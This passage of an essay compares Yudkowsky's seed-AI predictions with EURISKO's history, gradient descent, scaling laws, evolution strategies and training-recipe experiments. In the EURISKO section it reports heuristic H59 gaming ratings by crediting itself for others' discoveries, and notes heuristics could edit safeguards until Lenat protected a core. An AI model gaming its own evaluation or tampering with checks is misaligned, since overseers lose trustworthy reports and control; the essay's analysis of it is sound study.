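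Some of this success came from quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat said most of the findings were loopholes of this kind and told him little about real naval warfare. Experienced players had been misled by ideas from real combat, which EURISKO didn't have.

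Lenat also did much of the work himself. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the ratings of ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. The fleet included a tiny, unarmoured ship that was almost impossible to hit and served as insurance against defeat. According to Lenat and colleagues, EURISKO had undervalued this ship. Lenat noticed it one morning as the only survivor of a fleet that had lost badly. The 60/40 split is only his estimate, and a run without his morning edits would have been a better measure.

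EURISKO's response to the rule changes is more informative than its first win, because it shows whether the program had learned anything reusable. The organisers of a regional tournament in February 1982 announced a dozen changes only a couple of days beforehand. One limited a battle to 40 exchanges of fire, and another made monetary damage the measure of victory. EURISKO still had its "nearly extreme" rule, and in two days it designed a ship with huge weapons and no defences. The fleet had forty of these ships, one to send forward in each exchange, and it won. Lenat and his colleagues said that without its stored heuristics the program would have had to start over.

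### The chip designs

In 1981 Lenat began working on chips with William Sutherland and James Gibbons, a Stanford electronics researcher who had made some of the first chips with several layers of circuitry. Few people had designed chips in three dimensions, so there were hardly any human heuristics to copy. After trying a more physical model, they represented each device as a small block of tiles, each made of metal, insulator or one of three kinds of silicon.

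A basic switch has a channel tile between two tiles of the same kind of treated silicon, with a metal tile above the channel. In the common "n" type, current can pass when the metal is at a high voltage. One of EURISKO's heuristics was to make structures more symmetrical, so the program added a second metal tile below the channel. Current could then pass when either metal tile was at a high voltage, so the device was a compact way to compute OR. The same change to a "p" switch, which passes current when the metal is at a low voltage, gives NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true. The twelfth device crossed the two kinds of current in a single layer and computed both functions at once. Gibbons made working copies in April 1982.

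Six of the first twelve designs were exceptionally valuable, and they all came from the symmetry heuristic. Gibbons had already invented one other design independently, which is decent evidence that the heuristic was producing designs an expert would want.

It's hard to say how much the heuristics improved on unguided search. Lenat and colleagues report that unguided search produced a device every 0.9 seconds, and one in 10,000 was valuable. With about a hundred heuristics, the program took 30 seconds per device, but one in ten was valuable. At those rates, the heuristics produced a valuable device every five minutes instead of every two and a half hours, a thirtyfold gain. But Lenat and colleagues also put the unguided success rate below one in a billion, after thousands of hours of runs. At 4,000 devices an hour, even 10,000 hours would cover only 40 million devices, so that can't have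 been a measured rate. Lenat later gave a third figure, one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. If those candidates took 30 seconds each, finding one interesting device would take over four hours. The working devices are good evidence that guidance helped, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

EURISKO's work on simulated evolution bears more directly on Yudkowsky's argument about changes that help only in combination. Lenat had it design imaginary animals, which competed and left mutated offspring. When changes in two traits tended to occur together in improved animals, EURISKO made a rule to mutate both traits together. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat reports almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress with the rules. So a search can learn from correlations to make coordinated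 changes, without a model of why they help. But it must first come across the combination, and if each change is harmful by itself, that is no easier than before.

### What happened when it changed itself

Lenat had represented the program's main loop as frames so that EURISKO could improve it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's inadequate knowledge of programming. One of its edits to its own code broke a check on the edges of the chip model. EURISKO then reported a new memory circuit that would work only if the device were twisted and joined into a Möbius strip.

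Smaller edits sometimes succeeded. Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, has a fast test for whether two things are the same object (EQ) and a slower one for whether they have the same contents (EQUAL). EURISKO conjectured from examples that whenever EQ succeeds, EQUAL does too. It tried putting EQ in front of EQUAL, which made EQUAL faster. The speedup revealed a flaw in that version of Lisp, which its maintainers fixed. EURISKO also replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, but a few were improvements.

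This is roughly what an optimizing compiler would do if it chose its optimizations badly. It fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a program without real intelligence would get stuck at the level of a compiler, at least for EURISKO's own code. The circuits and fleets EURISKO designed were much more inventive, but they didn't make it better at writing programs.

The ratings failed in a different way. An early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999, almost the maximum, and Lenat couldn't see what was good about it. When he monitored it, he found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it gained worth from discoveries it hadn't contributed to. Since heuristics had full access to the program's code, they could also have changed any safeguard he added there. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the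 program couldn't modify.

EURISKO tested its fleets in a simulator that heuristics could not influence, but a heuristic's rating depended on records that heuristics could write. Another heuristic stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Why small edits worked

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) reconsidered where the two programs got their power. Lenat came to attribute much of it to Lisp. Previously, AM's power had seemed to come from its large body of heuristics, and its limit had seemed to be that it couldn't find new ones.

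AM defined each mathematical concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Small edits like this often produced reasonable mathematics because John McCarthy had designed Lisp around mathematical ideas. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs, and that its success looked "much more like a fluke".

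With a vocabulary of 20 words, there are 3.2 million possible five-word definitions and about ten trillion ten-word ones, so a program searching blindly will find useful ideas only if they can be expressed briefly in its language. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its success rate fell.

Each of EURISKO's first heuristics consisted mainly of two large pieces of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some of these pieces ran to over a page. Almost any edit ruined the heuristic. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into dozens of specialised slots, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple edits began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO created some of the slots itself. In the chip work, many heuristics contained code to check whether the current task was to simulate a particular kind of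 thing, so the program added a slot called IfSimulating that held only the name of the thing.

After that change, pointing a heuristic at a different kind of simulation took a one-word edit, whereas previously it had meant altering a block of code without breaking the rest. A good representation can therefore turn several changes that have to happen together into a single change, which random edits can find quite easily. Yudkowsky's argument for deliberate redesign was strongest where improvements need many coordinated edits, but how many edits an improvement needs depends partly on the language used to describe it.

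Someone still has to find that language. McCarthy found it for AM, and Lenat found most of it for EURISKO by looking through the heuristics for code that kept recurring. EURISKO could follow the same procedure, and it created about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics. But its edits were productive largely because people had built their own understanding into the representation before the search began.

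### Critics and a stalled programme

Other researchers doubted that Lenat had shown what made the programs work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a broader problem in artificial intelligence, that nobody clearly states the theoretical content of large, impressive programs. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance" and thought such work gave later researchers little to build on. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

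These criticisms hold up well. Lenat gave two explanations for AM's success, its heuristics and its language. Running the same heuristics on a badly matched language, or making random edits in the well-matched one, could have separated the two explanations. Lenat called the case for his later conclusions "admittedly circular" because he had drawn them from the results they were supposed to explain.

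In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Haase reimplemented EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a program called Cyrano, which also got from set theory to numbers. This supports the claim that the method could rediscover elementary mathematics, but doesn't show that it could go much further.

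EURISKO's figures suggest why it slowed down. In about 500 hours of mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was a powerful new one specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Somebody also had to enter the concepts for each new field and find a suitable representation. Lenat turned to Cyc, an enormous hand-built store of general knowledge. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on EURISKO, he began Cyc to supply what EURISKO was missing.

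For forty years hardly anyone could check any of this, because Lenat didn't release EURISKO's code and later said he had kept no copy. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for filenames from Lenat's thesis and found his old files in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) reports that the files had been password-protected until Lenat's death, and that another user had since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". That user, seveno4, published the code in *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a modern revival of Lenat's Lisp system.

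The recovery shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, which some people had come to doubt. It doesn't confirm the 60/40 split or the success rates. Repeating the tournament work would require the right Traveller files, many simulated battles and a decision about what to do without Lenat's morning edits. Lenat did much of his later work inside a running memory image at Xerox, which has probably been lost, so the surviving files may not match the program at its best.

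EURISKO mainly changed its concepts, heuristics and slots, and only occasionally its code. Heuristics, many of them written by Lenat, proposed the changes, and simulations, ratings and Lenat's own judgment determined which were kept. The program had labels for what its parts did and statistics on what had worked, but almost nothing that explained why. Some gains made it better at making further improvements, since the fleet rules sped up later fleet design and the lesson of H12' ruled out a bad kind of edit. These gains helped mostly within one field or with one kind of edit, and never led to the chain of ever larger improvements that Yudkowsky expected from a seed AI.

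## Large language models: capability from gradient descent and scale

Lenat spent six years dividing EURISKO's heuristics into pieces small enough for simple edits to improve. A neural network starts out in such pieces, because it consists of numbers, and a tiny change to one of them nearly always changes the output only slightly. Large language models acquired their abilities through an enormous number of these changes, which a fixed procedure calculated from examples. The procedure worked without anyone understanding what was happening inside the network. Language models are therefore the hardest case for Yudkowsky's argument, although the procedure is also very different from blind search.

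### From random weights to answers

Training starts with random weights and a very large collection of text, which a program has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(next token | the text before it)

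If the network gives the correct word a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.61. At 2% it is 3.91, and at 50% it is 0.69. Training reduces the average loss over the whole collection of text. A network that goes from 1% to 2% would still almost never guess the word, but its loss would fall by 0.69, so improvement shows up in the loss long before it is useful.

A network can predict some text much better if it has the right internal mechanisms. A network that can add will predict what follows "37 + 48 =" better than one that has memorised common sums, and one that keeps track of a program's variables will predict code better. Gradient descent produces these mechanisms without anyone designing them, by strengthening whatever arrangement of weights lowers the loss. Researchers have to look for the mechanisms in the network after training.

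After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. Developers train it further, often on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a program or a person scores them. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) describes a standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's rating is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Gradient descent then makes the highly rated answers more probable and the others less probable. If two out of eight answers to a maths problem are right, each right answer is rated 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

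If all eight are wrong, every rating is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, less than 1% of its groups of eight will contain a success. So when only a fully correct answer gets a reward, reinforcement learning has the same trouble as the random editor of the sorting routine, whose half-finished improvements all failed the test. It depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

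### Every weight's direction at once

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Backpropagation calculates this for every weight with one forward run of the network and one backward run. The backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so the whole calculation takes about as much as three forward runs. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to compare would take about a billion runs per step for a network with a billion weights.

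Backpropagation works by reusing results. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by the first weight and the result by the second. With an input of 2 and weights of 3 and 0.5, the middle value is 6 and the output is 3. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the loss falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in the output. The second weight multiplies the middle value of 6, so the loss falls at a rate of 4 × 6 = 24 per unit of that weight. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, and the second weight then multiplies the result by 0.5, so the rate for the first weight is 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4. In a deep network, backpropagation computes each layer's rates from those of the layer after it, so it doesn't have to retrace the whole path for each weight.

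Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its rate. If it multiplies the rates by 0.001, the weights become 3.004 and 0.524. The predicted fall in the loss is 0.592, and the actual fall is 0.571. If it multiplies the rates by 0.01 instead, the predicted fall is 5.92, which is impossible because the loss was 4. The rates describe the slope at one point, so predictions based on them get less accurate as the step gets longer.

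Random changes to the weights are far less efficient than steps along the gradient. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of *d* dimensions, the expected size of the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is about √(2/(π*d*)), or about 0.000025 for a billion weights. A short random step therefore changes the loss, on average, by about a forty-thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss.

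Gradient descent is neither blind search nor deliberate redesign. It has no representation of what any weight is for. It changes a billion weights together, but it calculates how the loss varies with each weight as if the others were fixed, so it doesn't account for how the changes affect one another. The guided editor of the sorting routine tried ten rewrites and kept the fastest, whereas gradient descent measures before it makes a change and usually applies the change without checking that it helped. People watch the loss during the run and intervene if it rises.

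### Predicting the loss from the compute

A common rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model as six operations per weight per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes the other four. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) applies the rule to BERT large, an early language model. For 303.4 million weights and 3.3 billion tokens, the rule gives about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

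Research since about 2020 has found that models improve predictably as weights, training text and compute increase, as *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This regularity is known as a scaling law. For compute, it usually has the form

L(C) = E + a · C<sup>−b</sup>

where L is the loss and C is the number of operations. E is a floor that more compute doesn't lower, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and researchers find a, b and E by fitting the curve to small runs.

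Suppose three small runs use 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations and reach losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68. (The figures are made up but realistic.) The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.42, which is 0.7 times as much. If the pattern holds, the next three tenfold increases will lower it by 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14. A run a thousand times larger than the biggest should therefore end with a loss of about 2.04. These runs fit a floor of 1.70 and an exponent b of 0.155.

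A developer can make this prediction before paying for the large run. The developer can't tell from it how the larger network will achieve the lower loss, and can tell little about which new tasks the network will be able to do. The law is an observed regularity and could stop holding. But it has held well enough for companies to improve their models by spending more on the same procedure, without any new insight into how the models work. People have also improved the procedure, mostly by experiment.

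### Why the gaps didn't stop it

Yudkowsky argued that a process limited to small, individually useful steps would miss changes that help only when made together. Gradient descent is such a process.

The two-weight network shows one way around the problem. If the input and target are both 1 and both weights start at zero, changing either weight alone does nothing, because the other still multiplies the result by zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves both weights unchanged. But if both start at 0.01, increasing either one slightly reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight grows by about 20% per step at first, and the output passes 0.9 after about 30 steps. Two parts that seem to require each other can grow together if each can exist in a weak form, unlike Yudkowsky's examples of codons and lines of code, which are either present or absent.

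This doesn't always work. Suppose that two changes, *x* and *y*, each running from 0 to 1, alter a network's performance by 3*xy* − *x* − *y*. Making one change fully without the other lowers performance by 1, while making both fully raises it by 1. Near zero, performance falls as either change increases, so gradient descent will undo whatever small part of either is present. It completes both changes only if their starting amounts add up to more than two-thirds. Continuous weights narrow the gap but don't remove it.

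Networks rarely get stuck in such places, and the usual explanation is that they have so many dimensions. Where the slope is zero, the loss can curve upwards or downwards in each direction, and gradient descent is stuck for good only if the loss curves upwards in all of them. Otherwise the point is a saddle, and a small push in the right direction is enough to leave it. If the curvatures were independent coin tosses, a point of zero slope in a network of only 1,000 weights would have about one chance in 10<sup>301</sup> of being a true trap. With billions of weights, some other change will very often lower the loss.

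Good solutions also seem to be connected. Researchers can often find a path through weight space between two separately trained networks along which the loss stays low. Hoy and colleagues trained the same model by two very different methods, then tested mixtures of the resulting weights at three points on the straight line between them. Accuracy never collapsed, and the mixtures often performed at least as well as either trained model.

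This explanation is weaker than it sounds. Curvatures don't behave like coin tosses, and a network can spend a long time on nearly flat ground without being trapped. Hoy and colleagues' two networks started from the same pretrained model, so they show little about networks that start from different random weights. The absence of traps would explain why the loss keeps falling, but not why it falls far enough for a model to write working programs.

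Gradient descent fails on some problems in just the way Yudkowsky described. Suppose a network must report whether the number of ones among 20 particular digits of a 1,000-digit binary input is odd, without being told which 20. Any 19 of them give no information about the answer, so a network that has found only some of the right digits does no better than chance, and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Text may contain few problems of this kind, or language models may not have learned them, and average loss could fall in either case.

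Networks train easily partly because people designed them to. Very deep networks trained badly until researchers found suitable starting weights and added shortcuts that let a layer's input bypass it. Lenat had to do similar work on EURISKO before its small edits became productive.

### Nearly blind changes to a finished model

Since 2025, researchers have also improved large language models without gradients, using evolution strategies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model in each round and added random noise to every parameter of each copy. They scored the copies on a task and averaged the 30 noise patterns, weighting each one positively or negatively by how far its copy scored above or below the mean. They added a small multiple of this average to the original model and began another round.

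In the Countdown task, the model has to reach a target number using arithmetic on a few given numbers. For instance, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Qiu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the GRPO figure is from the better of two settings.

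| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Reinforcement learning hardly improved the smallest model, probably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its own answers. Hoy and colleagues found a smaller difference on a newer model with four billion weights. Evolution strategies, the nearly blind method, reached 78.6% on Countdown against 74.5% for GRPO, and were between one and six points ahead on three other tasks.

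Only the changes to individual copies are blind in this method. It uses the scores of all 30 copies, whereas natural selection would let the best ones reproduce. The weighted average is a rough estimate of the gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions and with small enough noise, the average update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows. With only 30 samples, the estimate is extremely poor. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that the method moves the network 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in a useful one. Simple geometry gives about the same ratio for 30 random directions in a model with seven billion weights.

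Nearly all of the movement is therefore a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for the distance it moves the weights: the square root of α²*dT*/*N*, where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of rounds and *N* the number of copies. In their experiment α was 0.00075, *d* about four billion, *T* 100 and *N* 30. The formula gives 86.6, and they measured 87.28. GRPO moved the weights a distance of 1.00 on the same task.

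Such a long random walk would presumably wreck most programs, but it does little harm here because moving a large pretrained network's weights in most directions barely changes what the network does. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* concludes that the useful part of the update remains fully effective as long as the noise is too small for curvature to matter. However, after Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies to train their model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas training with GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that the method progressively eroded older skills.

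Researchers disagree about how well searching with plain random noise can work. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method ineffective and unstable at the scale of language models, because random directions are almost at right angles to any useful one. It restricts the search to a small space built from descent directions, which makes the search much less blind. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes some failures of small populations to the way programs rescale scores. With two copies, rescaling turns every difference, large or small, into the same pair of ratings. One run with two copies collapsed with rescaling but recovered when it was switched off.

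Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed the repeated rounds. They made up to 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model, kept the best 50 versions, and combined their answers by vote. Given the same amount of training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. On Countdown, a model with seven billion weights reached 70% after 3.2 minutes on 200 chips. The vote matters a lot. The single best version did substantially worse, and the other methods reached about 79% when they also used a vote. Much of the gain can be superficial. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers the model had already got right, and 12.3 came from problems it had previously got wrong.

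According to Gan and Isola, random guessing works because useful changes to a large pretrained network are common and become more common as models grow. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models and found versions of 12 of them that did better on the same school maths problems. But Gan and Isola's method failed to improve a model with 0.1 billion weights, and its accuracy stayed near zero on models without pretraining.

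Pretraining is much harder without gradients. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) reports that gradient estimates from forward runs alone fail at it, because their variance grows in proportion to the number of weights. Sarkar and colleagues did pretrain a very small language model from scratch, using 1,048,576 random variations per step. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a conventional network trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but it needed about 180 times as many hours of computing. Both losses are well above those of large language models, which get below one bit per byte. The two networks also had different designs, and the conventional one used a plain form of gradient descent rather than the refined versions that developers prefer.

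These methods are attractive mainly because they use less memory. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) estimate in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* that training a model with 30 billion weights takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with backpropagation and 60 without it. Results with these methods support only the claim that nearly blind search can adjust a large network after gradient descent has made good adjustments easy to find. Building the network by such search still takes an enormous amount of computation.

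### What the success of deep learning shows

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued from cases like these that general methods that use more computation have always won in the end, and that search and learning are the two that scale without apparent limit. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers kept building their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and eventually a method that used less human knowledge and more computation overtook their approach.

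Yudkowsky had mocked typing in knowledge fact by fact, which Sutton also opposed, and both thought that the contents of a mind are too complicated for a simple theory. Yudkowsky concluded that designers should plan a system of many specialised parts, while Sutton thought they should build only the methods that can find the complexity, and that the search "should be by our methods, not by us." Language models fit Sutton's advice much better, because they came from a fairly simple design and a great deal of computing, an approach close to what Yudkowsky had called physics envy.

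But Sutton's examples are all about knowledge of a subject, such as chess openings or the shape of the vocal tract, so they don't show that understanding is useless for designing a learning method. Somebody had to work out the mathematics of backpropagation, and it is far more efficient than measuring the effect of each weight by trial. Yudkowsky's low opinion of evolution as a designer has held up fairly well.

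His claim that builders need to understand what they are building has held up less well. He made it in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", an essay published on 7 December 2008. A later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, summarizes the essay as saying that trying to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is commonly fails, and that real progress requires this understanding. A reader of the repost replied that people can build things they don't understand, since machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work and beat other methods even though nobody understands them. Language models have since supported the reader's point, because people built them without fully understanding how they work.

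The essay was part of Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would improve. They returned to the debate in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's top suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search found and to predict the winner, and the improved network guides the search in the next games.

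Yudkowsky pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero passed human level after three days without studying any human games. It was also simpler than its predecessor, using one network instead of two. He took this as evidence against Hanson, who expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components. Yudkowsky added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the program's gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". His case for rapid progress had rested mostly on self-improvement, but Go programs had gone from beatable to far beyond human level in about two years without it.

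Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is weak evidence about how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. He thought the complexity of actual broad systems, such as the human brain, was much better evidence, and said that artificial ones would count too once they existed. Language models are now a fair example. They have simple designs but complex weights, so whether they support his view depends on which kind of complexity he meant.

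AlphaGo Zero is mixed evidence on whether AI systems improve through deliberate redesign or blind search. DeepMind's researchers simplified the design deliberately, and presumably had reasons to expect this to help, but the system's knowledge of Go came entirely from search and gradient descent. The improvement consisted of removing specialised parts, whereas the 2002 theory had called for more of them.

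In 2002 Yudkowsky wanted an AI's designers to plan the whole system. By 2025 he was describing AI in almost the opposite way from his early texts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that modern AIs are grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the weights it produces. They regard this lack of understanding as a danger, so they don't see the method's success as a reason to recommend it.

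Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than his arguments against Hanson had suggested. His defence is essentially that the different route AI took doesn't change how far it can go. He still expects an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to be able to take over its own improvement, but is less sure about AI below that level. On this view, gradient descent replaces the years of programming that he thought a young seed AI would need. It may produce minds as far from the best possible design as those evolution produced, which would leave plenty of room for deliberate redesign.

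That position is consistent, and nothing in the history of language models refutes it. But holding it means giving up much of what he wrote between 2000 and 2002, when he explained how to build a capable AI as well as what one could do afterwards. The claim is also now about systems more capable than any so far, which makes it much harder to check.

### An improver that stays the same

The first four of the five questions have fairly clear answers for pretraining. Pretraining changes the weights, and the candidate changes come from the gradient. The procedure accepts practically every step it calculates, while people judge whole runs by their results on text and problems that the model hasn't seen. Nothing in the procedure represents why a change works, and the people running it mostly don't know either.

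It is less clear whether a gain makes the improver better at improving. Backpropagation follows the same rules throughout training, whatever the network has learned, so the improver becomes no more capable. But the gains do make the network easier to improve. Random changes that would be useless to an untrained network can make a large pretrained one better at arithmetic, and reinforcement learning can start only once a model sometimes succeeds. AlphaGo Zero comes closer to strong self-improvement because its network helps produce the moves it learns from next, but its rules for searching and learning stayed as DeepMind's programmers had written them.

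## How training recipes are chosen: sweeps, ablations and architecture search

Gradient descent sets the weights of a language model, but people choose everything else, including the layout of the network, the training text, the learning rate and the exact form of gradient descent. These choices make up the training recipe. Backpropagation is little help with most of them because it calculates the effect of tiny adjustments, and adding a layer or switching to a different collection of text is not a tiny adjustment. Developers usually have to train one model with a change and another without it, then compare the two. They understand some of the changes they try far better than others.

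### One model, over a hundred experiments

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this work. The company, which hosts and develops open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. Its researchers started from the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 and ran more than 100 ablations. Strictly, an ablation removes or swaps one component and measures what changes, but developers use the word for almost any comparison in which one thing differs.

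Most of their architecture tests trained a model with about a billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which took eight chips a day and a half. Other tests trained the full three-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens. A small test took about 0.17% of the arithmetic of the final run and a large one 0.9%, by the rule of six operations per weight per token.

When a change helped, the researchers added it to the baseline and tested the next change against that. Their rule was "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." This resembles evolution as Yudkowsky described it, since the recipe improves one step at a time and each step has to be useful (or at least harmless) when it is added, though the proposed changes are far from random.

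One test by Hugging Face concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up information from earlier tokens. The small test model had 32 attention "heads" that look for different things at once. If every head keeps its own record of every earlier token, the records take up a lot of memory, about 4 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens in a Llama model with eight billion weights. Heads can share records to save memory, and researchers can calculate the saving in advance, but they need an experiment to find out how sharing affects the quality of the answers. Hugging Face found that groups of two, four or eight heads could share with roughly no loss, while larger groups did clearly worse, and chose groups of four for SmolLM3. Separate records also add weights, so the researchers removed two of the 16 layers from the version without sharing to keep the models the same size. That version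 therefore differed from the others in its number of layers as well as in sharing.

The researchers sometimes accepted a change that showed no benefit in their own test. Training programs pack unrelated documents into one long sequence, so a model predicting a line of code may be able to use text from a recipe earlier in the sequence. Blocking this made no difference to the loss in the small test. The researchers blocked it anyway, because doing so speeds up training on long texts and Meta had found that it improved results on them.

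Predictions made without testing were often wrong. For instance, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, apparently because the papers' style is so narrow, even though they seem like excellent training text. The tests were also imprecise because the researchers, to save time, used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks. If a model gets half of those questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a single benchmark could not reveal most small gains.

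The researchers still had to restart the final run after a trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that splits a network across several chips. The billion-weight tests hadn't used that code, since the whole model fitted on each chip. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that after the main run, the researchers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

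| Work on SmolLM3 | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Ablations for pretraining | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Ablations for the later training stages | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |

Companies that do more of their own research spend a much smaller share of their research computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, so the pattern holds across very different budgets.

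Besides experiments on recipes, the remainder includes generating artificial training text, basic research, and training models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the arithmetic is probably smaller. SmolLM3's comparatively high figure makes sense because it covers a single project that began with a proven design. OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024, as the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

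### Grids, random draws and parabolas

Developers run hyperparameter sweeps to choose numerical settings. In a grid search, they pick a few values for each setting and try every combination, while a random search samples combinations at random.

Suppose a model's final loss depends on the learning rate η like this (the formula is made up):

loss = 3.00 + 0.20 × (log<sub>10</sub>(η / 0.003))²

James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio explained in 2012 that random search has an advantage over a grid because usually only a few settings have much effect, and nobody is sure in advance which ones. In a simple example, a developer has nine runs to tune two settings. The best learning rate is 0.003, and the other setting has no effect, though the developer doesn't know that. A grid with three values of each setting tests learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 three times each, and its best loss is 3.046.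 Nine random runs test nine different learning rates. If the developer draws them from the same range on a logarithmic scale, there's an even chance that at least one lands within about a fifth of the ideal value, which gives a loss of about 3.001.

The developer could do better still by fitting a parabola to the grid's three results. The parabola's lowest point would be at exactly 0.003, because the made-up loss is itself a parabola. Real loss curves are close enough to parabolas for the method to be useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, fitted a parabola at each size, and drew a trend through the lowest points to predict the best rate for other sizes. These methods don't require a theory of why the best rate changes with size.

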